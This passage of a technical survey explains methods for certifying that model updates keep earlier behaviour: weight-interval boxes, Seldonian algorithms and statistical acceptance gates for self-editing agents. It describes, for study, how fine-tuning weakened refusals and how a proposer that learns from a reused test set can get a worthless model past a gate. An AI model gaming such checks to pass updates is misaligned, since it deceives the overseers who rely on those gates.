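Suppose a model scores the input $(x_1,x_2)$ as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with weights $w=(1,-0.5)$. The specification requires the score to stay positive at two inputs, $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$, where it is now 1.5 and 0.5.

Let each weight move by up to $h$ in either direction. The score at these inputs is lowest when both weights fall by $h$:

$$\text{at } (2,1): \; 1.5-3h, \qquad \text{at } (1,1): \; 0.5-2h.$$

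The second limit is tighter and stays positive as long as $h<0.25$, so any box of weights with a half-width below 0.25 is safe.

Suppose the owner chooses 0.24, so that $w_1$ may lie between 0.76 and 1.24 and $w_2$ between −0.74 and −0.26. Retraining then produces $(0.8,-1.1)$, which scores −0.3 at $(1,1)$. An ordinary gate would reject this candidate, but here the training program moves it to the nearest point in the region, an operation called projection. For a box, projection clips each weight to its limits, so the first weight stays at 0.8, the second becomes −0.74, and the score at $(1,1)$ rises to 0.06.

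The certificate covers only the listed inputs. At the unlisted input $(1,1.5)$, the original model scored 0.25, but the clipped model scores $0.8-1.11=-0.31$. Anyone who relied on a positive score there no longer gets one, even though the update stayed inside the certified box.

The box also excludes good models. Suppose a new task needs a positive score at $(1,5)$. The highest score in the box is −0.06, at the corner $(1.24,-0.26)$. The weights $(1,-0.1)$, which lie outside the box, score 0.5 at the new input and also pass at both old inputs. The owner can reach them by computing a second box around the corner, but only with the old inputs. The corner scores 0.98 at $(1,1)$, so a box with a half-width of 0.48 around it is safe, and that box contains $(1,-0.1)$.

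Projection is an older idea from adaptive control, where a controller adjusts its estimates of unknown physical quantities as it runs. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) uses projection to keep those estimates in a fixed set, and separately proves that the controlled system stays safe.

### From two weights to a network

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set $T$ of parameter values that contains the current ones and satisfies

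$$\forall \theta' \in T: \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big] \le \delta.$$

Here $\phi$ measures the error on input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the average is over the data of the task to be preserved, and $\delta$ is the largest error the owner will accept. In the experiments, $\phi$ is one minus the accuracy. The definition puts no condition on the data used for later updates, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses that data. A region that contains only the current model also fits the definition but allows no change, so the difficulty is finding a region large enough to be useful.

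This calculation uses stored examples as fixed inputs and lets each weight range over an interval, whereas the verifiers in the previous section fixed the weights and let the inputs vary. For each example, the interval rules give a lower bound on the correct class's score and upper bounds on the other classes' scores. If the lower bound exceeds all the upper bounds, every network with weights in those intervals labels the example correctly. The share of examples that pass this test is the certified accuracy, and every such network is at least that accurate on the stored examples. Computing it takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

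The floor is pessimistic partly because the calculation searches for the worst weights separately for each example. If the network fails on the first example with one setting of the weights and on the second with another, both count as failures, even if no single setting in the box fails on both.

To find a large box, the method uses a Lagrangian, a standard device for maximising one quantity while limiting another:

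$$L(\alpha,\lambda) = |T(\alpha)| + \lambda\,\big(\delta - \bar\phi(\alpha)\big).$$

The vector $\alpha$ holds the limits of the box, $|T(\alpha)|$ is its size, and $\bar\phi(\alpha)$ is the interval bound on the average error. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily error is penalized. The program alternates between adjusting the box to increase $L$ and adjusting $\lambda$. When the bound exceeds $\delta$, $\lambda$ rises and the box shrinks, and when the bound is below $\delta$, $\lambda$ falls and the box can grow. Accuracy changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient, so the program searches using the probability assigned to the correct class. It then certifies the final box using the actual accuracy.

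A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In the two-weight example, half-widths of 0.01 for $w_1$ and 0.48 for $w_2$ are also safe, since they add up to less than 0.5. This box has a twelfth of the area of the square one, but it suits a new task that mainly requires changing $w_2$. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found a similar effect. In one search their box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left most room for learning the next task had appeared early. The later growth seemed to be in the ranges of weights with little effect on the output. They therefore save boxes during the search, certify each one, and choose among them during training.

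A certificate computed on stored examples also needs a margin before it applies to future cases from the same source. By Hoeffding's inequality, at 95% confidence the margin is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.2 with 10,000. To guarantee 90% accuracy with 1,000 examples, the owner therefore needs a certified accuracy of at least 93.9% on them. The 5% risk applies once to the whole box, so it does not grow as updates accumulate, as it would with a per-update error rate.

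This argument requires examples that played no part in choosing the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out data, but their pseudocode uses the same dataset for training and for finding the box. An owner would do better to certify the finished box on fresh examples.

### One box inside another

When a model learns several tasks in turn, each task gets its own box, and later training has to stay where all the boxes overlap. Suppose the second task requires the negative score at $(1,1.5)$ from the earlier example. That score stays negative throughout any box centered on the clipped weights $(0.8,-0.74)$ with a half-width below 0.124. With a half-width of 0.12, the second box allows $w_1$ from 0.68 to 0.92 and $w_2$ from −0.86 to −0.62. It overlaps the first box for $w_1$ from 0.76 to 0.92 and $w_2$ from −0.74 to −0.62. Training on a third task would have to stay within this overlap,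 which has a twelfth of the area of the first box.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, an early version of this approach. After each task, InterContiNet starts from the widest weight intervals that fit inside the previous ones and shrinks them until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen share of the measured accuracy. On the first of five tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the network scored 95.3%. A share of 95% therefore guaranteed that its accuracy on this task would never fall below about 90.5%.

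With a share of only 5%, the guaranteed minimum accuracy on the first task was below 5%, but the measured accuracy stayed above 90% throughout. The two can be this far apart because the guarantee has to cover the worst model in the box, and ordinary training has no particular tendency to produce that model.

Keeping the old skills did not ensure that the network learned the new ones. Wołczyk and colleagues split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into five pairs of digits and trained a network on one pair after another. At the end, it scored 98.9% on average when the pair was identified for each image, but 40.7% when it had to choose among all ten digits. A network trained on all the digits together scored 98.5% on the ten-way test. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ten-way scores were 19.1% for training in sequence and 82.7% for training on all the classes together.

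Other methods that store no old data also did badly, so the boxes are not the only cause of these low scores. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks but sets no hard limit, reached 18.9% on the digits and 11.8% on the photographs. A method that trains the network to imitate its own earlier outputs did better than InterContiNet on the digits, with 49.4%, and worse on the photographs, with 13.9%.

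InterContiNet computes its guarantee on the training data and adds no margin for new cases. It also excludes networks with batch normalization, a common component that rescales signals using running averages. These averages keep changing as the network processes new data, so limits on the weights do not restrict them.

### How much the model could still learn

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their boxes on four kinds of task. The part of the model that could change after the first task varied widely.

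| Benchmark | First task | Later tasks | What later training could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One pair of digits | Four more pairs | The whole network, with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer |
| CIFAR-10 | An animal and a vehicle | More such pairs | Only the classifier at the end of a pre-trained ResNet18 |
| Hate speech | Comments from the Jigsaw dataset | One of five other datasets | One linear layer |
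| Sentiment | English text | Text in other languages | One linear layer |

On MNIST, all the methods learned the new pairs of digits and retained the old ones when the pair being tested was specified. The box method was competitive with EWC and similar techniques when the network had to choose among all the digits seen so far. It was also competitive on average when the network only had to tell odd digits from even ones, and in that test it retained the first pair better. Its boxes left the weights more room to change than InterContiNet's boxes, which tended to collapse.

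The paper plots certified and measured accuracy for all four benchmarks but does not list the numbers. It describes the certified minimum accuracies as non-trivial and the measured results as matching or exceeding those of methods without guarantees. On CIFAR-10, the results are for a small classifier attached to a fixed image network, which is much easier to certify than a whole network.

For the hate-speech tests, the researchers trained a linear layer on the output of five commercial or open embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. They certified a minimum balanced accuracy, a measure that gives hateful and harmless comments equal weight, and then updated the layer on another dataset while keeping its parameters inside the box. Accuracy on the new dataset was sometimes slightly lower than the comparison method's and sometimes equal or higher. But the comparison result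 came from only one embedding model, M2-BERT, trained with EWC, so where a different model did better, better embeddings may have been the reason.

The sentiment tests used the same procedure and compared the boxed layer with EWC using the Voyage-3 embedding model. With three of the embedding models, the boxed layer did about as well as that baseline, and occasionally better, while largely keeping its performance on English.

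A smaller MNIST experiment with two tasks gives the clearest figures on how much a box limits new learning. When the box was computed without any knowledge of the second task, the network kept its old skill by hardly learning the new one. Its accuracy on the second pair of digits was only 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four digits seen so far.

The researchers then used a small sample of second-task data to find the weights that mattered for that task, and froze most of the others while computing the box. With 82.5% of the weights frozen, accuracy on the second pair rose to 73%, though it varied widely between the 15 runs. With 95% frozen, it fell to 7% or less. When they used only first-task data to decide which weights to freeze, the best result was 39%. Previewing the next task does not weaken the guarantee, because it changes only the shape of the box. But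 someone has to know roughly what the next update will be for, which is realistic for a planned new language and much less so for an unexpected change in patients.

If the model cannot learn a new task well enough, the method can also use stored examples to compute a new box around the model's current weights, much as Scrivens chained balls. In the hardest MNIST setting, this version stored up to 15,000 images and beat a well-known method that also stores old data. However, each new box used only 200 examples from each earlier task, and at that sample size the Hoeffding margin is almost nine percentage points.

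Computing the box was fairly quick. For two MNIST tasks, the whole procedure took 43 seconds on average, including 13 seconds to compute the box. Ordinary training took 16 seconds, and InterContiNet took 70.

### Agents with a list of forbidden actions

An agent that must never take certain actions needs a stricter specification than accuracy, which is an average. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the box method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent's policy is a network that assigns a probability to each available action in each state.

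An action is unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. A state with at least one unsafe action is safety-critical. SafeAdapt lists every safety-critical state with its safe actions, then computes a box in which every policy picks a safe action in all of those states. Anisimov and colleagues call this box a Rashomon set.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

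- The states and actions are finite in number, so the list can be complete.
- Every safety-critical state has at least one safe action.
- The original policy already passes the safety test with enough margin.
- In use, the agent always takes its most probable action and never draws one at random.

The search again needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and SafeAdapt uses the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has $M$ safe actions and their total probability exceeds $M/(1+M)$, the most probable action must be safe. For example, with two safe actions and one unsafe action, the threshold is 2/3. Above it, at least one safe action has a probability above 1/3, and the unsafe action has a probability below 1/3.

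Below the threshold, the total probability of the safe actions can rise even as the agent switches to an unsafe one. A policy that gives the two safe actions probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and the unsafe action 0.40, acts safely with a safe total of 0.60. Changing these probabilities to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 raises the safe total to 0.61, but the agent now takes the unsafe action because it is the most probable. SafeAdapt therefore requires the total to stay above the threshold everywhere in the box, rather than just maximizing it.

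After each training update, the program clips the weights back into the box. The list contains every safety-critical state, so there is no unlisted point like $(1,1.5)$ and the certificate needs no margin for sampling.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a lake without falling into holes. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. The second task in each world has the holes or apples in different places. The table gives averages over ten training runs with different random seeds, measured after the agent had adapted to the second task.

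| | Unconstrained training | EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frozen Lake** | | | |
| Safety-critical states handled safely, old map | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Safe episodes, old map | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Reward, old map (1.00 before the update) | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Reward, new map (0.00 before) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Poisoned Apple** | | | |
| Safety-critical states handled safely, old layout | 93% | 93% | 100% |
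| Safe episodes, old layout | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward, old layout (1.96 before) | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Reward, new layout (−0.04 before) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, the agent trained with EWC still acted safely in 94% of the safety-critical states, but forgetting how to act safely in the few others made it fall into a hole in 40% of episodes on the old map. SafeAdapt avoided this and learned the new map just as well.

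In Poisoned Apple, agents trained with the other two methods also forgot some safe actions, but only in states they never reached, so the certificate prevented no accidents. SafeAdapt's reward on the old layout fell by more than half, as did the reward under unconstrained training. The certificate protected only the behaviour in the specification, which covered eating poisoned apples but not finding good ones.

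On larger lakes, SafeAdapt stayed fully safe on the old map. Its success rate on the new map was 100% on 4×4 and 6×6 grids and 88% on 8×8, where the other two methods both reached 100%. These figures are labelled as averages over ten runs in the results table, but 88% fits seven successes in eight.

The certificate covers only the old map, so a SafeAdapt agent could still fall into one of the new holes during or after learning. This kind of guarantee is most useful when old conditions will return, as in Wołczyk and colleagues' example of a car that trains through the summer and must still be able to drive in snow. If the old holes are gone for good, the box restricts learning to prevent accidents that can no longer happen.

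### Blocking the action instead

If the unsafe actions can be listed, a separate filter, often called a shield, could block them and let the agent train without limits. Anisimov and colleagues reply that a shield has to run alongside the agent at all times and can hide that the agent no longer behaves safely on its own. These drawbacks matter if the shield might fail or the device has no room for one. But in a small grid world, a lookup table would block the same actions without restricting what else the agent learns.

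Both approaches need the list, which grows quickly as the environment becomes more complex. An 8×8 lake has 64 squares, but a robot with ten sensors that each give one of 100 readings has $10^{20}$ possible states. A rule such as "never step towards an adjacent hole" can generate the labels automatically, but SafeAdapt still has to compute a bound for every safety-critical state. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli apply a related method to Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft whose position and speed vary continuously. They report that, of the methods they tested, only this one provably kept the original behaviour, and that the agent could still learn.

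*SPoRt* (2025) limits behaviour instead of weights. It caps the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking any given action to a trusted policy's, which bounds the probability of a violation. But these ratios multiply over an episode. If each action may become 1.1 times as likely, a sequence of 50 actions may become $1.1^{50}\approx117$ times as likely, and a violation rate of 0.1% could rise to almost 12%. Over 100 actions, the calculated bound exceeds 100%, so it is no longer useful.

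### Why the early layers freeze

Interval bounds combine values that cannot occur together, as in the tiny network of the previous section, and they get looser as networks get deeper. Suppose that changes to an early weight can move a hidden signal $s$ anywhere between 0.4 and 1.2, and that the network scores the correct class as $2s$ and the wrong one as $s$. The correct class always wins, but its lowest score is 0.8 and the wrong class's highest is 1.2, so the interval calculation cannot certify the example. The search has to narrow the range of the early weight to get a certificate.

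A weight in the last layer affects only one class score and adds much less to this problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore expect boxes in deep networks to allow almost no change in the early layers and most of the change near the output. Linear bounds, like those that α,β-CROWN uses, could loosen this restriction but would take more computation.

This is a serious limit for language models. In the hate-speech and sentiment tests, a frozen language model supplied the inputs to a linear layer, but the harmless fine-tuning that weakened refusals in Cao's experiments changed weights throughout the model. Certifying a box for that kind of training would require useful bounds through dozens of layers and a computable measure of refusal. For now, the method suits a small trainable component on top of a frozen model, such as a content filter that has to learn new slang while still catching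 the abuse it already detects.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a developer could eventually publish a model together with its box, so that customers can fine-tune the model without losing the certified behaviour. A developer that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers can enforce the box's limits by clipping any weight that crosses them. A customer who has downloaded the weights can ignore the limits, but an inspector with access to the new version can detect this by comparing each weight with its two limits, without verifying the model again.

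## Statistical tests for accepting an update

A statistical test runs the candidate on examples it has not seen and scores the results. It doesn't have to compute bounds through the whole network, as certifying a box of weights does, so it works on systems of any size, including agents that edit their own prompts or code. But the owner has to accept a stated chance of error and supply enough test data to keep that chance small.

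### Constraints with a permitted failure rate

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed Seldonian algorithms, which take their name from a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. *Science* published a later version of the work in 2019. The user supplies a measure of harm, $g$, and a permitted failure rate, $\delta$. The algorithm $a$ turns data $D$ into a model $a(D)$ and must satisfy

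$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A positive $g$ means too much harm. The probability is over random samples of data, so if many users each collected their own data and ran the algorithm, at most a fraction $\delta$ of them should get a model that breaks the constraint.

A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of its data to search for a promising candidate and the rest to compute an upper limit on the candidate's harm. If the limit is above zero, the algorithm returns "no solution found", and the owner keeps the current model. The safety test needs separate data because the search favours candidates that happen to look harmless on the data it uses.

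A test of the Seldonian algorithm used a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, whose treatment policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. The constraint barred new policies from making dangerously low blood sugar more common than under the initial policy. In 200 trials, a standard learning algorithm often returned policies that violated this constraint, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and three to six months of data were enough for it to find improvements.

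A second experiment used the records of 43,303 students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian variants kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. In both experiments the user had to know which harm to measure. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address harms the user never considered. The flattery that OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025 is an example of such a harm.

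### What a gain of two points costs

A gate can compare two versions by running both on the same case and subtracting the incumbent's score from the candidate's. If scores lie between 0 and 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1. Let $\bar d$ be the average difference over $n$ independent cases. Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 implies that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the true average gain is at least

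$$\bar d - 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The gate accepts the candidate if this lower bound is above zero, which requires

$$n > \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\bar d^{\,2}}.$$

For an observed gain of 0.02 and a 5% chance of error, the gate needs $2 \times 2.996/0.0004$, or about 15,000 pairs. If each pair were one day's bed forecast at Perth, collecting them would take 41 years.

An owner who expects many updates can limit the chance of ever making a false acceptance by setting an error budget, which caps the sum of the individual tests' error rates. Dividing a 5% budget evenly among 100 updates allows 0.05% for each and raises the requirement to about 38,000 pairs per update. Each test is then a hundred times stricter but needs only about two and a half times as much data.

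Hoeffding's bound requires more data than necessary when the two versions usually agree, because it allows for differences of −1 or 1 on every case. Suppose they disagree on 10% of cases, with the candidate right on 6% and the incumbent right on 4%. The gain is still 0.02, but the empirical Bernstein bound, which accounts for the small variance, needs only about 4,100 pairs. A test that assumes the average follows a bell curve needs about 670, but its 5% error rate is only approximate.

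Cases on which both versions give the same answer also don't need a label, because they add nothing to the difference in accuracy, whatever the right answer is. Needing fewer labels can make strict gates practical. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a release gate that measures accuracy to within one percentage point, with 99.9% reliability, from about 2,000 labels per test.

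### Betting on the candidate

Hoeffding's bound requires the tester to fix the number of cases in advance. A tester who checks after every case and stops as soon as the test passes has many chances to accept an update by luck, so the real error rate is higher than the stated one. E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is no better than the incumbent.

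One way to build an e-value is to bet on the candidate, starting with a wealth of 1. Each time the versions disagree, the tester stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of the current wealth on the candidate being right. A win multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-\lambda$. If the candidate is no better, the wealth does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The tester can therefore check the wealth after every case and accept the candidate as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of accepting one that is no better. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

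*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses this test as a gate for agents that rewrite their own prompts, with a fixed stake of one half. Each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each loss halves it, so eight wins in a row are enough for acceptance ($1.5^8 \approx 25.6$), but seven are not ($1.5^7 \approx 17.1$).

The stake affects which improvements the gate can detect. In the earlier example, the candidate wins 60% of the disagreements. With a stake of 0.2, its wealth typically reaches 20 after about 150 disagreements, or 1,500 pairs. With a stake of one half, its wealth tends to shrink, because the losses reduce it more than the wins increase it. The gate would then probably reject a real gain of two points however much data it had. At that stake, wealth tends to grow only for candidates that win more than about 63% of disagreements.

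ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 models that solve school mathematics problems. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real and large improvement. A greedy gate accepts any candidate that scores higher on 40 reused questions. It accepted 3.4 changes per run for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 42% of them brought no gain on 120 separate questions. PACE accepted one change per run, which removed the harmful instruction.

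In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find and the models' answers varied at random. The greedy gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted an average of less than one change per run.

PACE resets the wealth to 1 for each candidate and allows up to a 5% chance of false acceptance each time, so 100 worthless candidates could produce up to five expected false acceptances. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the guarantee covers single decisions and not whole runs; a guarantee for a whole run needs an error budget.

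### How to spend the budget

Equal shares are only one way to divide a budget. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, the October 2025 paper on the Statistical Gödel Machine, give update $t$ out of a planned total of $B$ the share

$$\delta_t=\frac{\delta}{t\,H_B}, \qquad H_B = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1B.$$

This favours early updates but requires the owner to know $B$. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses a schedule that can run for ever:

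$$\delta_k=\frac{\delta}{3.39\;k\,\ln^2(k+1)}.$$

The constant 3.39 makes the shares add up to $\delta$. With a constant of 2, they would exceed that budget by 69%. The table shows what each schedule requires under Hoeffding's bound, for an observed gain of 0.02 and a total budget of 5%.

| Update | Equal shares of 100 | Wu's schedule for 100 | Sengupta's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 38,000 pairs | 23,000 pairs | 17,000 pairs |
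| 100th | 38,000 pairs | 46,000 pairs | 59,000 pairs |
| 1,000,000th | not covered | not covered | 116,000 pairs |

Even the millionth update needs less than seven times as much data as the first.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The Statistical Gödel Machine uses a lower bound or an e-value in place of the original Gödel machine's proof. It first screens each proposed change with a few short training runs. If the result looks promising, it retrains the current and modified versions with more random seeds and applies the strict test. In one variant, only these confirmation tests count against the error budget.

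Wu and colleagues tried ten changes to the training settings of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The gate accepted only the sixth, which altered two settings and raised average accuracy over 30 seeds from 56.05% to 61.56%. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, the gate rejected every change. One of them gained 2.9 percentage points in a screening with four seeds, but scored 72.62% against the incumbent's 76.65% in the confirmation with 12 seeds. The confirmation also trained the models for more than twice as long, so the early gain may have been real for short training rather than luck.

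The certificate for the CIFAR-100 change is weaker than it looks. If accuracy can differ by up to 100 points in either direction, Hoeffding's bound requires about 1,500 seeds to certify a gain of 5.5 points, even if that test uses the entire 10% error budget. The reported lower bound of +0.31 from 30 seeds therefore assumes a much narrower range, and the figures are consistent with capping each seed's difference at one percentage point.

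A bound on capped gains gives little information about rare large losses. Suppose a change gains two points on nine seeds out of ten and loses 30 points on the tenth. With losses capped at 10 points, its average gain is +0.8, but its true average is −1.2. Nothing suggests that this happened on CIFAR-100, where the measured average was strongly positive.

The size of that gain is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues list the incumbent at 56.05% in both the short screenings and the longer confirmation, and at only 57.45% in the rounds after the accepted change. If the 56.05% came from shorter training than the 61.56% did, the new settings account for only part of the difference.

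### When one candidate's evidence helps the next

The e-value version of the Statistical Gödel Machine has a more basic problem. Its wealth carries over from one candidate to the next:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,E_t,$$

where $E_t$ is the evidence from candidate $t$ alone. With $\delta=0.1$, the gate accepts a candidate when $W_t$ is at least 10. Wu and colleagues state that the chance of ever accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent is then at most 10%. This is true only while every candidate so far has been no better.

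Suppose a good candidate raises the wealth to 12 and the gate accepts it. The next candidate scores 0.02 lower than the new incumbent on each of five pairs. The wealth falls only to $12 \times 0.98^5 \approx 10.8$, so the gate accepts this candidate too, although all the evidence about it is negative. If a good candidate instead narrowly fails, leaving the wealth at 8, a worthless successor could reach 10 with a probability of up to 80%.

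Carrying wealth over can also block good candidates, because their gains must first offset earlier candidates' losses. Wu and colleagues stake the full wealth on every pair, so a single pair with the worst possible difference reduces it to zero. The e-value test could then never accept another candidate.

The repair is to reset the wealth to 1 for each candidate and accept the candidate only when the wealth reaches $1/\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is that candidate's share of the budget. The error does not affect the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 decisions, because they used lower bounds computed separately for each candidate.

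Even with the repair, the gate certifies only a better score. In Wu's paper, a harmful change is one that lowers the score, but an agent can solve more tasks while refusing fewer dangerous requests. An owner who also cares about safety needs a second test that measures harm, as in a Seldonian algorithm. If a candidate must pass both tests, the safety test can keep its full error allowance, because an unsafe candidate is accepted only if it passes that test.

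### Five gates on the same tasks

In November 2026, Gao, Qi and Cui compared these gates in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. Each agent's language model was fixed, but the agent could edit its reasoning rules, memory, workflow and document selection. Each agent started with deliberate weaknesses and had 30 rounds to improve. A gate could use up to 40 examples per round from a pool of 200, and the researchers measured the results on 300 other examples.

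The TRUST gate limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse than the version they replace. This goal is looser than avoiding every false acceptance, so the gate can take more risk after accepting several updates. A language model sets how much of the budget to use on each candidate before the test begins. Poor choices waste budget, but the limit still holds.

The table gives averages over three benchmarks and two models.

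| Gate | Final gain (percentage points) | Accepted updates that were no better | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein | 0.0 | none accepted | 0.0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding | 2.8 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

Even with an error budget as high as 50%, the two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three updates in total across all runs because the samples were small. With 40 examples, Hoeffding's bound requires an observed gain of 32 points in the first round and 52 in the thirtieth.

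The greedy gate finished only about a point behind TRUST overall and beat it in two of the six settings, although almost half of the updates it accepted were no better than the incumbent. Repairing the deliberate weaknesses produced gains large enough to make up for many mistakes. However, the largest drop in its agents' performance along the way averaged 5 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its experimental results. With the settings in the experiment, the guarantee is that on average no more than 30% of accepted updates lose ten points or more. Smaller losses do not count, so an agent could decline through a series of them, as in the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues simulated.

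### Certificates for an agent that edits itself

Sengupta's system, published in July 2026, tests changes and also limits what can change. Its language model stays frozen, but the agent can adjust how often it uses each of a set of short strategy instructions. It can also edit its harness, the surrounding software that contains its prompt, tools, memory and step limits.

To test a harness edit, the gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds. In simplified notation, it accepts the edit if

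$$L_k - \varepsilon\,W_1 \ge -\tau.$$

Here $L_k$ is an anytime-valid lower bound on the average gain, computed with edit $k$'s share of the error budget, and $\tau$ is a small tolerated loss. $W_1$ measures how far the edit shifts the distribution of rewards. The gate subtracts a multiple of $W_1$ because an edited agent's actions affect which situations it encounters, and these may differ from those in the test. If the evidence is too weak, the gate returns "no solution found", as a Seldonian algorithm does. Each round produces a certificate that records the decision and how much of the error budget the round used.

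The certificate covers only the agent's average reward on the test tasks, where the reward is the best test result the agent reached during a task. The correction depends on $\varepsilon$, the agent's sensitivity to its own changes, which the owner has to guess. Sengupta says the individual statistical tools have published guarantees but does not prove that the combination is safe when an agent proposes its own edits.

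The experiments used 52 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. An agent built on GPT-5.5 solved 29 with the new algorithms switched off and 34 with the main set switched on. With GLM 5.2, the count rose from 24 to 28. These were single runs. The gate for harness edits was not used because one round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for all the other algorithms together.

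When Sengupta ran that gate by itself, it accepted no edits, so the agent ran in the same configuration that had solved 29 tasks. This time it solved 36. The seven-task difference between two runs of the same configuration is larger than the five-task gain credited to the algorithms. Certifying a gain of that size with Hoeffding's bound would take about 650 tasks, and the whole benchmark has 500.

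A simpler check in the same system did prevent a mistake. Many of the agent's edits failed because they did not match the current code, and stray formatting marks seemed to be the cause. The system tested a fix by removing the marks from 34 failed edits. All 34 still failed, so it rejected the fix.

### When the proposer learns from the test

All these bounds assume that the candidate does not depend on the test cases. Reusing a test set breaks this assumption if the proposer learns from the results, even when it never sees the cases.

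Suppose the test is to predict 1,000 recorded tosses of a fair coin. A proposer submits 101 models that guess at random and learns only whether each scored above or below 50%. It then reverses the guesses of the models that scored below 50% and combines all 101 by majority vote. Each model now gets only about 51.3% of the recorded tosses right, but the combined model gets about 60%. With a 5% error budget spread over all 102 candidates, Hoeffding's bound requires 56.2%, so the gate accepts the combined model, even though it can be expected to get only 50% of new tosses right.

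The extra feedback caused the problem. If the gate had reported only whether it accepted each model, it would almost certainly have rejected all 101, and the proposer would have had no useful information.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved a formal version of this observation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Until the first acceptance, every answer is "rejected", so someone could have written down the sequence of candidates in advance, and the ordinary bound holds. Each acceptance can come at any of $m$ points in the sequence. With at most $B$ acceptances, there are at most $m^B$ possible histories, so reusing the holdout set multiplies the chance of falsely accepting a given candidate by at most $m^B$. More generally, $k$ bits of feedback multiply that chance by at most $2^k$.

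The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of these factors. The table applies them to 100 updates, again with an observed gain of 0.02 and a total error of 5%.

| What the proposer learns from each test | Total pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38,000 |
| The verdict, with at most five acceptances | 153,000 |
| The verdict, with any number of acceptances | 381,000 |
| A score with 1,000 possible values | 3.5 million |
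| Anything, with a fresh test set for every update | 3.8 million |

Reporting detailed scores therefore uses up nearly all the savings from reuse. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) describes the same two extremes for teams of human developers. The ordinary calculation fails when each model depends on earlier test results, and using fresh data at every step restores the guarantee but is very expensive. An owner can also replace the test set only after an update is accepted. With five acceptances, this takes at most six sets of 38,000 pairs, or 228,000 in total.

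Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, a reusable holdout for proposers that need more than a verdict. It compares a candidate's average scores on the training data and the hidden test data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals very little about the test set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

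In theory, the number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set. But the number of candidates that fit the training data much better than new data can grow only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out this limit. The constants in the proof are large, too. For 100 questions, an accuracy of 0.02 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 35 million test cases, even if only one candidate overfits. A gate that returns only verdicts needs far fewer test cases.

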